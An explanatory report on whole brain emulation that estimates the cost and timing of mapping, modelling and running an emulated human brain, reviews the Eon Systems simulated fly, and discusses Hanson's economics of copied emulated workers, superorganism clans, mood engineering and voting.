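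Mismeasurement probably doesn't explain the gap. Michael Spence, another Nobel laureate in economics, thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics (reported in Khanna 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*). Official figures do miss much of the value of free services, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth between 1995 and 2014 by only 0.03 percentage points a year. The error would have to be far larger to hide growth of 30%.

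The lag could be long if companies use AI mainly to do their existing work with fewer people. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that productivity figures won't show the boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building new things. New products need factories, permits and customers, all of which take time even with better software. Robots would also have to get much cheaper and more dexterous before they could take over most physical work.

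The lag in adoption could be short if AI systems become able to join a firm as a new employee does, without anyone redesigning the firm around them. Competitors would then have to hire them too or lose business, and the remaining limits would be mostly hardware and law. Brain emulations would fit into existing jobs more easily than any AI system of 2026, so their lag would probably be shorter once they existed and were cheap enough to employ.

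## Estimating when a human brain could be emulated and what it would cost to run

Emulated workers can change the economy only if someone can make one and run it for less than a human worker's wage. Nobody has yet emulated any brain, even a worm's, well enough for the copy to learn and remember as the animal does.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a detailed plan for emulating a human brain in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The idea was largely theoretical at the time. The roundworm *C. elegans* was the only animal with a complete connectome, and electrodes could record from a few hundred neurons at once. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found that the rate at which researchers can collect data from living neurons had grown about a hundredfold since 2008. They also estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly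 on emulation.

The work has three parts: mapping a brain's structure, learning how its parts behave and change, and running the resulting model on a computer.

### Mapping the structure

To make a connectome, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

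| Animal | Neurons | Best map so far |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from about ten individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain |

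The human sample is less complete than it sounds. By 2025, people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The newest map of a fly's wiring, published in September 2026, is of a male (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). It contains 166,700 neurons, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. Earlier maps of a fly's brain stopped at the neck, but this one includes the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

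The map also shows that small differences in wiring can have large effects. Male and female flies behave very differently, yet fewer than 5% of the neurons in the male brain are found only in males or differ in shape between the sexes, and 12% have different wiring. A map with a few percent of the connections wrong might therefore describe a rather different animal, although random errors might do less harm than differences that evolution selected.

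Reconstructing the male fly took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work, or about half an hour per neuron. Even at that rate, a mammal would take far too long, and mammal neurons are more complex than a fly's. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, puts the proofreading time for a mouse neuron at 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.4 million people.

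Better software is quickly reducing the human proofreading needed to trace neurons. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts it about 80-fold, which would let a person proofread a mouse neuron in half an hour, the time a fly neuron takes now. A whole mouse brain would then need about 17,500 years of work, which is still too much for any laboratory but no longer out of the question. E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart by colour.

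### What a map would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that the price would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human to map a whole brain for a billion dollars.

The mouse target looks close, since proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000 and an 80-fold saving would bring that to $12.50. The human target is much further away. The price fell 165-fold in roughly 38 years, halving about every five years. At that pace, going from $100 to one cent would take almost seventy years. A project with a $30 billion budget could afford 35 cents per neuron, which the same trend would reach in the mid-2060s. The trend is only a rough guide, since the prices come from different animals and new methods have arrived in bursts.

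Cost estimates for mapping a mouse brain have already fallen a great deal. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, with up to 17 years of work. Schons now sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in his essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. He multiplies by a thousand for a human brain, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one, at today's equipment prices.

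Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out single synapses. Technicians can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. In the best demonstration of imaging at this level of detail, one microscope covered a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that speed, imaging a human brain in a year would take 900,000 microscopes. Other light microscopes already collect data 56 times as fast, but not yet in enough detail. If engineers could combine that speed with the detail, about 16,000 microscopes would be enough. Each microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, for a total of $3 billion to $4 billion before staff, chemicals and data processing.

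Storage is expensive too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Compression could reduce this by up to 128 times, based on recent work.

All these estimates for humans extrapolate from fragments, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The fly team plans to map two small fish in the near term, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and be ready to scan the whole brain by 2033.

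### Learning how the parts behave

A connectome does not show how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). To learn these properties, researchers have to record living neurons, preferably while switching some on and off to see how the others respond.

No one has recorded every neuron in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. They run for only minutes to hours, and most are too slow to catch individual signals. The largest mouse recording covers about a million of the brain's 70 million neurons, measured twice a second. Schons thinks an ideal recording would measure every neuron 200 times a second.

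The worm shows that a connectome alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had the worm's connectome since 1986, and a 1980s computer chip could easily have simulated 300 simple neurons. But the best worm model, published in 2024, covers 136 neurons and reproduces one kind of behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards food. Researchers found one reason when they activated neurons one at a time and measured the response in the others, testing more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without crossing a synapse.

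Critics of emulation often bring up the worm. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists into loops as it crawls and its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second. This is a fair point about the recordings, but it doesn't resolve the problem of chemical signals, which larger brains also use.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that missing data limits today's models more than computing power does. One group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 steps, or 15 seconds, ahead. If accuracy kept improving with more data as it did in that study, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The model would still predict only neural activity, without accounting for what the worm senses.

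Complete recordings of mammal brains will not be possible for the foreseeable future, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues instead propose collecting complete maps and recordings in worms, fish and flies, learning from them how structure determines behaviour, and using those rules to infer from dead tissue alone how a mammal's neurons behave. Nobody knows yet whether rules learned from a fly will apply to a mouse, let alone a person.

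### Learning how the parts change

Memory is even harder to emulate. A neuron's response to a signal takes milliseconds, and physiologists understand it fairly well. Learning changes the strength of synapses over minutes and hours, and the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones over days and weeks. An emulation without these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not remember what a customer had asked for that morning, so it would be useless in most jobs.

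The rules for these changes are hard to observe because the methods that show a synapse in enough detail also destroy it. Researchers can see a synapse before or after it changes, but not both. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate each one in a known way, and take it apart after a set time to see how it changed. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows whether a million or a hundred million is closer to the number needed, or whether neurons in a dish learn the way neurons in a brain do.

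Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with forming memories, although both leave the brain's wiring almost untouched at first. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem like the original person on an unfamiliar drug, and drift further from them the longer it ran.

### The simulated fly

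The most publicised brain model of 2026 simulates a fly's brain and body, and was built by the company Eon Systems. Its brain comes from a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, based on the earlier connectome of a female fly. Every neuron in that model follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, slowly losing charge, and firing when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical the first neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. The researchers adjusted a single number, which scales all the connections, until sugar on the tongue made the feeding neurons respond about as strongly as in real flies.

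They then compared the model with experiments on feeding and on cleaning the antennae. The model got 91% of its 164 predictions right, such as which neurons respond to a taste or which ones a fly needs to feed. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring determines a lot of what a fly does. But the tests covered only two well-studied circuits. Neurons in the model are also silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active, and nothing in the model changes with experience.

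Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected this brain to a body. When the simulated fly touches food or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and translates that activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster". The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself, then walks on and eats.

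However, separate controllers, not the brain, work out how to move the legs, and engineers had already trained them to imitate real walking. The team used only a few command neurons, while a real fly has more than a thousand, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The visual system is connected but has little effect on the fly's behavior, and Eon calls it somewhat "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are "largely missing".

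The male map could replace one of these shortcuts. It includes the nerve cord, through which the brain's commands reach the muscles, so a future model might generate walking itself. Within days of the map's publication, enthusiasts were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault checked the code behind several and found that most did not run a full loop from senses to movement. The best-known video shows a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. Its creator said the model had been trained on a single song and barely used what the fly saw.

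### Mistaking a map or a simulation for an emulation

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's announcement, but Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies". They disagree partly because they use different definitions.

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions of simulation and emulation from Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or notice that it was missing.

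Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, also list what a "minimal brain emulation" must have: nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, and neurons that work at realistic speeds. The list doesn't include learning. The fly model comes close to meeting it, so Eon's claim is less outlandish by this standard than it sounds. It still falls well short of the stricter definition, under which the copy also has to learn and remember. (Shiu is one of the authors of the 2025 report, works on Eon's fly and owns shares in the company.)

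The economic argument needs the stricter definition of emulation, because employers pay for workers who can learn. Neither the number of neurons nor the share of correct predictions measures how close a model is to an emulation. A complete connectome does not by itself produce behaviour, and a model can get 91% of its predictions right in two circuits while the rest of the simulated brain does nothing.

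Simulations of the human brain show the same problem on a larger scale. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 graphics chips to run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The run covered about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120 of normal speed. It showed that computers can handle a model of that size, but the model wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

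### When it might happen

Schons gives the most specific current forecast. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, given enough money. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these figures optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times as high, a mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, so his range for a human emulation runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. Even the early end requires prices to fall faster than they have so far. He extrapolates that mapping alone would cost about $100 billion for the first human brain with present equipment, so a complete emulation for tens of billions assumes that microscopes and data processing become much cheaper first.

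Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough of it. The result would be a typical human brain without any particular person's memories or personality. This is a problem for Hanson's economics, which assumes that copied workers arrive already trained, because a generic brain would lack professional knowledge such as accounting.

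A generic emulation could still lead to a copyable worker if its learning worked properly, because its owners could educate it once and then copy it. Twenty years of upbringing at five times human speed would take four years. At the running cost of $40,000 an hour calculated below, that would cost about $1.4 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the emulation itself. But the model would have to learn correctly over decades of simulated time, and scientists understand learning less well than the other parts of the problem.

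Nearly all current forecasts have human-level AI arriving before brain emulation. The AI Futures Project's dates are only a year or two away. The survey by Grace and colleagues gives even odds of machines doing every task by 2047, which is later but still about the same as Schons's optimistic date for emulation.

### What an emulated worker would cost per hour

The computation needed to run an emulation depends mostly on synapses. A human brain has about 170 trillion of them. If a fairly realistic model updates each one 10,000 times a second, with about eight arithmetic operations per update, the synapses require roughly 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. Neurons account for about 2% of the total.

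Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion of these operations a second. (Its much higher advertised speeds are for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is useful for AI but not for a brain's scattered connections.) The model would therefore need about 200,000 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, one emulated person would cost about $400,000 an hour to run. The actual cost could be several times higher, because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

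But most of those updates are unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires one to five times a second, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps no signal reaches a given synapse. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal arrives. This might reduce the total computing only about 25-fold, because the neurons still need continuous updates.

Memory then becomes the limit. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, including whatever it needs for learning, even when the synapse is idle. This takes about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the emulation needs about 44,000 chips, at roughly $80,000 an hour. Nobody has tested whether the weakest synapses could be left out without changing the person. If they could, 20,000 chips might be enough, at $40,000 an hour, and a very large saving of memory might bring the cost down to $20,000 an hour.

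These 20,000 chips could run the emulation somewhat faster than a human brain. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. Calculating the neurons takes about 11 millionths of a second per step. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 millionths of a second, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each step can take only 10, which is too short even for the calculation. An hour of the emulation's work therefore costs between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on its speed.

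The next table compares these costs with the $200 an hour that a skilled professional costs an employer. It assumes that the price of computing halves every two years, the rate Hanson used, which is close to the long-run trend for graphics chips.

| Case | Operations per second of thought | H100-class chips | Cost of an hour's work | Fall needed to reach $200 | Time at current trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
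| Every synapse updated at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | 200,000 | $400,000 | 2,000-fold | 22 years |
| Optimised, human speed | 6 × 10^17 | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200-fold | 15 years |
| Optimised, five times human speed | 6 × 10^17 | 20,000 | $8,000 | 40-fold | 11 years |
| Matching the brain's abilities | 10^15 | 15 | $30 | None | Already there |

The last row estimates the computation needed to do what a human brain does, not to simulate its neurons. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough with the right program, but no known way of copying a brain would produce such a program. As an estimate for emulation, his figure would be too low by a factor of several hundred to more than ten thousand. The $15,000 machine worker in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth calculation also relied on an estimate of what the brain does, so that price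 is for AI, not for an emulated person.

Even $200 an hour is expensive for a worker. To compete with somebody who costs $40 an hour, an emulation at human speed would have to become 1,000 times cheaper, which would take 20 years at the same trend. Costs may also fall more slowly than this, because the trend describes processing speed, whereas an optimised emulation mainly needs memory, and data-centre construction was pushing memory prices up in 2026. If costs halve only every two and a half years, reaching $200 an hour would take 19 years instead of 15.

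The cost of the original scan matters much less, because its owners pay it only once. If a scan and model cost $30 billion and the copies worked a total of a billion hours, they would add $30 to the cost of each hour. Running day and night, 10,000 copies would take a little over eleven years to work that many hours.

There aren't nearly enough chips for that many at present. The forecast behind *AI 2027* projected that the world would have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together, they could run about 2,000 emulated people.

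### How the date changes the price

High running costs would matter much only if emulation came soon. If the first human emulation ran in 2030, two more halvings would have cut its cost to about $10,000 an hour. A few governments or companies might pay that to emulate an exceptional person, but it would be too expensive for ordinary work such as accounting. If the first emulation ran in 2048, in line with Schons's optimistic date, the same trend would bring the cost to about $20 an hour, or about $90 with the slower halving.

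If emulation arrives late, emulated people would be cheaper than many human workers from the start. The economy would have no earlier period of expensive emulations in which to adjust. This is close to Hanson's flooded plateau, where machines become able to do most jobs almost at once. There would be a strong case that emulation is enough to transform the economy, provided AI was not already doing the same work for less.

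AI is likely to be much cheaper than emulation by then. The 20,000 chips it would take to emulate one person with today's hardware could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. AI can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person who took four hours to write it at human speed would cost $160,000.

The gap is also widening. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, the cost of a given AI result would fall about 2,200-fold over three years, while cheaper chips alone would cut the cost of running an emulation less than threefold. AI also gets cheaper through better training and smaller, better-designed models. Most of those improvements don't apply to an emulation,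 because it has to keep the design of the brain it copies.

The 13-fold figure only covers tests that AI can already pass. A copied expert might be worth thousands of dollars an hour for work that AI can't do at any price, such as a job that takes years of tacit experience. The market for emulated workers therefore depends on how many such jobs remain when the first emulation runs. Some jobs might remain even if AI could do them, because a client or a court wants a particular person's judgement.

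### Making emulation cheaper or faster

Using simpler models of neurons, a common suggestion, would save little money in the optimised case, because the chips are needed to store synapses. To cut the cost, researchers would have to find out how many synapses an emulation can do without, or how much less it can store about each one. The fly model suggests that very simple neurons can still reproduce much of what a brain does. Simpler models can reduce the calculation for each neuron about a hundredfold, which could allow higher speeds, and they would need fewer measurements from the original brain.

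Distillation could save much more. Engineers would run the expensive emulation for a while, record what it does, and train a smaller neural network to do the same. AI companies already do this with their own models. The gap between 10^19 and 10^15 operations a second suggests there is a lot to save. Copying how somebody responds over the next few seconds might be fairly easy, particularly if engineers could train the network on the activity of each brain region as well as speech and behaviour.

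Copying how a person's beliefs and habits develop over years would be harder, because the training data would have to cover years of the emulation's life. Running the emulation for one year at human speed costs about $350 million at today's prices. The distilled copy would also be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, because it would no longer work the way the brain does. It might fail in situations the training left out. Hanson's economic argument would still hold, because a distilled accountant who does good work is still a worker that can be copied. But such a copy would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary AI system trained on human behaviour, and would face the same competition.

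AI might also bring the date forward by speeding up neuroscience. Automatic tracing with AI has already improved brain mapping more than any other single advance. Schons doubts that similar gains will extend to the whole process, because its dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. He also points out that a new discovery could make the job bigger, for example if an accurate model turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

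Even a superhuman AI would face some of these delays. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and preparing brain tissue takes several weeks. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would first test everything on mice, and perhaps on monkeys, to make sure it was collecting the right information. If everything worked the first time and funding were unlimited, these steps might take about six months in total. A year or more seems more likely. Checking that an emulation still behaves like the original after months of learning takes months, unless the emulation can run faster than the original did.

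So very capable AI could shorten the wait for brain emulation from decades to a few years. Unless that AI also made computing much cheaper, emulated workers would arrive while chips were still too expensive for them to be competitive. They would also have to compete for jobs with the AI that built them.

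## Working out what emulated workers would do to wages, population and power

Suppose each emulated person costs $2 an hour to run, about the current rent of a single H100 chip, and is no smarter than the person it was copied from. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out the consequences using the example of an emulated contract lawyer, and his reasoning applies to any job an emulation can do.

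### Wages and the number of copies

Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated lawyer. The copy would start without the original's job, spouse or possessions, so the lawyer agrees only if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. While legal fees are well above that minimum, the copy could even start out in debt for its own hardware, and lenders would have good reason to finance it. The lawyer and the copy then get the same offer, and they keep accepting until competition among the copies has pushed fees down to the lowest income they are willing to live on.

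Even if most emulated lawyers refused, a handful who accepted could supply the whole market, provided they couldn't agree among themselves to keep fees up.

Suppose that 100,000 human lawyers are at work at any moment, each charging $100 an hour, and that an emulated lawyer costs $2 an hour to run. If clients keep spending the same $10 million an hour on contracts whatever the price, the copies multiply to about five million and stop there, because any more would push the fee below the running cost. A human lawyer also has to charge $2 an hour, or $80 for a forty-hour week. If clients wanted only twice as much legal work as before, there would be 200,000 copies instead of five million, but the fee would still be $2 because the running cost determines it.

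Actual pay would be higher, because an emulated brain still needs rest. If it works 12 hours a day, it has to earn $4 per working hour to cover the cost of running for all 24. Employers could avoid most of this cost by copying a well-rested worker and deleting the copy when it gets tired, though they would lose whatever the copy had learned.

In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson described a plumber who makes a thousand copies every morning. Each does a two-hour job, then 999 of them end and one takes the rest of the day off. Together they run for 2,022 hours a day and work for 2,000 of them, so an hour of plumbing costs $2.02. The surviving plumber remembers working only two hours a day.

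Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* (an "em" is an emulated person) estimates that almost all wages would be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. A 2016 review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *The Age of Em*, raises the question of whether pay would be 1% or 50% above subsistence. Each hour of work would buy an emulation 36 seconds of free time at 1% above subsistence and half an hour at 50%.

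An economy can be rich even when pay is low, because the number of workers can grow faster than their pay falls. If there are 10,000 times as many workers and each earns a fiftieth as much, total wages are 200 times as high.

### Who gets the income

Some people could still earn a good living, since rich customers might insist on human waiters and musicians. Everybody else would need a source of income other than work.

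Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, because emulations would do so much of the work. But official statistics showing this could be misleading, because emulations would pay most of their wages to the owners of the hardware, energy and cooling systems that keep them running.

Hanson expects owners' wealth to grow about as fast as the economy. If their wealth doubles every month, $1,000 becomes $4,096,000 in a year. The next table shows how much people who spend $24,000 a year would need to own to live on the growth of their holdings. In the last row they pay their bills at the end of each month, and in the other rows at the end of each year.

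| Growth of holdings | $1,000 after a year | Holdings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $1,050 | $480,000 |
| 30% a year | $1,300 | $80,000 |
| Doubling every year | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Doubling every month | $4.1 million | $2,000 |

If wealth doubles every month, small differences at the start become enormous. Someone who begins with $3,000 and spends $2,000 a month has $4.1 million after a year. Someone who begins with $1,000 and has the same expenses runs out of money at the end of the first month. People in debt could do worse, because Hanson expects interest rates to match the growth rate of wealth, so a $1,000 debt would grow to $4 million in a year.

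Slower growth would leave many more people unable to live on what they own. Wages fall because copies of emulated workers are cheap, but how fast wealth grows also depends on how quickly companies can build factories and power stations. If the pace of construction held growth to 30% a year, wages could collapse, and people would need about $80,000 in wealth to live on it.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but still make most people much better off, because people have other income, such as returns on investments. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation. Whether someone without investments would be better off depends on what others decide to give them.

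In 1994 Hanson advised people to spread their savings over many kinds of assets and look for ways to trade part of their future wages for investments. He wanted governments to allow emulation and copying. If voters forced governments to act, he thought, a tax on emulations that compensated people who lost out would be better than a ban, though it would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. An emulated worker who needs all of a $2 wage can't pay a 20-cent tax out of it, so employers would have to pay $2.20 and would order fewer copies. But a tiny tax would be enough if growth was very fast. After a year of monthly doubling, 0.1% of output would be about four times the economy's entire initial output.

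### The world of *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book assumes cheap emulations and competitive, lightly regulated markets, and applies standard results from economics and other sciences to nearly every part of life. In the resulting scenario, most wages go to copies of about a thousand people, who are about as exceptional as today's Olympic champions and heads of state. All the copies of one person form a "clan", which borrows money, takes legal responsibility and negotiates as a unit. Most copies live only long enough to finish a short task. They work in virtual offices, and their hardware fills a few hot, crowded cities where cooling pipes take up about half the space.

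Hanson's typical emulation runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain. He assumes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, so an hour of thinking, as the emulation experiences it, costs the same at any speed. A thousandfold speedup would need hardware very different from the H100s in the earlier cost estimate, which could not reach even ten times human speed.

Speed would also change who can manage whom. In the 2012 talk, Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which each boss supervises four others. One person running 21 times as fast could replace the top 21 managers and would not need the meetings they hold to reach agreement.

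To an emulated worker running at a thousand times human speed, a month would feel like 83 years. An economy that doubled every month would therefore seem to grow by about 0.8% a year, more slowly than most rich countries today. A human parliament that took six months to pass a law would seem to take 500 years. Hanson expects the entire era to last a year or two by the calendar.

After a few centuries of experience, an emulated mind would probably become too inflexible to compete and would have to retire. Running it at a thousandth of human speed would cost about $17.50 a year, but at that speed it would experience very little of its retirement before something disrupted the civilisation around it.

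The blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes Hanson's own estimate of how reliable all this is. If the main assumptions hold, Hanson expects the analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations. Allowing for the chance that they don't hold, the figure drops to at least 10%. That is modest for a book with two pages on how people will swear. Its forecasts have very different kinds of support:

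| Forecast | What supports it | Would it hold for AI workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls towards running cost | Supply and demand, if copying is legal and sellers compete | Yes |
| Copies multiply until another would not pay | Supply and demand | Yes |
| Humans live on property or transfers | Falling wages, plus a guess that property rights survive | Yes, with the same guess |
| Firms train one worker and copy it many times | Cheap copying | Yes |
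| About a thousand people supply most workers | Investors choose the best, but the number is a guess | A few AI models might dominate instead |
| Most workers run a thousand times faster than people | A guess about hardware | Speeds would differ |
| Workers accept deletion after a short task | A guess about psychology | Only matters if the AI cares about surviving |
| Workers marry, gossip and practise religions | Human nature, plus guesses about who is productive | No |

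So the results for wages and population, which matter most to the economy, need no human minds. Most of the book's social detail does.

### Groups that act as one

Emulations in Hanson's economy mostly look after their own interests. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the aims of a group of related emulations, as worker bees do for a hive. He called such a group a "superorganism".

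Members of such a group would agree to be deleted, which ordinary emulations might resist. The group could save one member's mind at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times on short tasks. The group could also try out teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the one that learned best. It could test a copy's loyalty in staged situations, then delete each working copy before experience changed its values.

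When pay is close to subsistence, a small advantage can be enough to take over a market. If a group of emulated workers gets 10% more done in an hour than its rivals, it can pay $2.20 for hardware on which a rival could produce only $2 worth of work, and the rivals can no longer afford the hardware they need to exist.

Governments could forbid this, but Shulman expects competition between countries to undermine such laws. A country whose economy doubled every few weeks would soon be far stronger than its neighbours. It might also be more willing to fight, because a superorganism that lost 90% of its members in a war could replace them with copies as soon as it had the hardware.

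Shulman also thought such groups could help keep the peace. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of copies to inspect weapons sites, then restore each inspector to a state saved before the visit so that none could take military secrets home. The same methods could also supply a permanent dictatorship with police whose views never change.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that contracts and property rights would secure most of these gains without shared values. Before being copied, an emulation can agree that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for itself. Teams and firms today often share values, but nations mostly don't. Copies that learn different jobs also become different people, and merging their knowledge may be impossible. A group that keeps restarting from one saved mind loses much of what its copies have learned.

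This is a good answer for the economy, because the 10% advantage gives one group the whole market only if it is ahead in every job. If one clan is best at law and another at engineering, the result looks more like Hanson's thousand clans. The answer is weaker for armies and police forces, because a ruler may value loyalty more than skill. A million identical guards of average ability could keep a government in power even if a mixed force would be better at catching thieves.

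The argument doesn't depend on emulation either. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied it to intelligent software in general.

### What competition might take away

Whether emulated workers would enjoy their lives is hard to predict from their working conditions, because engineers could change their moods directly with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, points out that owners in an unregulated market would choose whichever mood produced the most work. That mood might be joyful eagerness, which could make the workers' lives wonderful, or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

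Bostrom doesn't find it very reassuring that most people today report being fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that one was healthy and had friends, and a copied worker might have nobody to impress. Bostrom also worries that a long series of profitable changes could remove consciousness altogether, leaving a productive economy that benefits nobody.

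Hanson noted in 1994 that investors could try drug-like changes or even torture on a copy, and restart it from the same state as often as they liked. He thought they would rarely need to, because people vary so much that investors could find somebody who was happy to work hard for little. He thinks emulations would like their lives, and asks readers to consider that world from its inhabitants' point of view before rejecting it. Alexander objects that the citizens of *Brave New World* are content too. He adds that existing drugs can already suppress sexual desire or hold people's attention on a task, so making workers who think only about work would not take a deep understanding of the brain. If owners also controlled their workers' feelings of reward, he sees little difference between such workers and machines.

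Bostrom claims only that nobody can rule out the bad outcomes. This is hard to dispute, and it is a reason not to let the market determine workers' moods, since the most profitable mood could be bad for almost everyone alive.

### Ownership, votes and deletion

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson lists four legal positions a cheap emulation might be in. It could be an illegal resident, a slave, a free person whose landlord can evict it from its hardware, or a free person whose lenders can repossess it. Wages fall in each case because owners and free workers both compete on running costs. He expects little profit from slavery, since a worker who earns $2 and costs $2 to run makes its owner nothing.

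The economist Bryan Caplan still thinks emulations would start out as slaves. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan expects that most people, and therefore the law, would not regard emulations as human. He also points out that humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and under what conditions. His view seems plausible for the early years, because slavery would stay profitable until copying drove wages down. The first owners would have workers whose labor was worth $100 an hour but who cost far less.

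One vote per person would not work among people who can copy themselves. If enough hardware were available, a candidate could spend $20 million to create ten million supporters and run them for an hour on election day. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would then have a thousand times as many votes as a human, so political power would go to whoever could pay for the most hardware.

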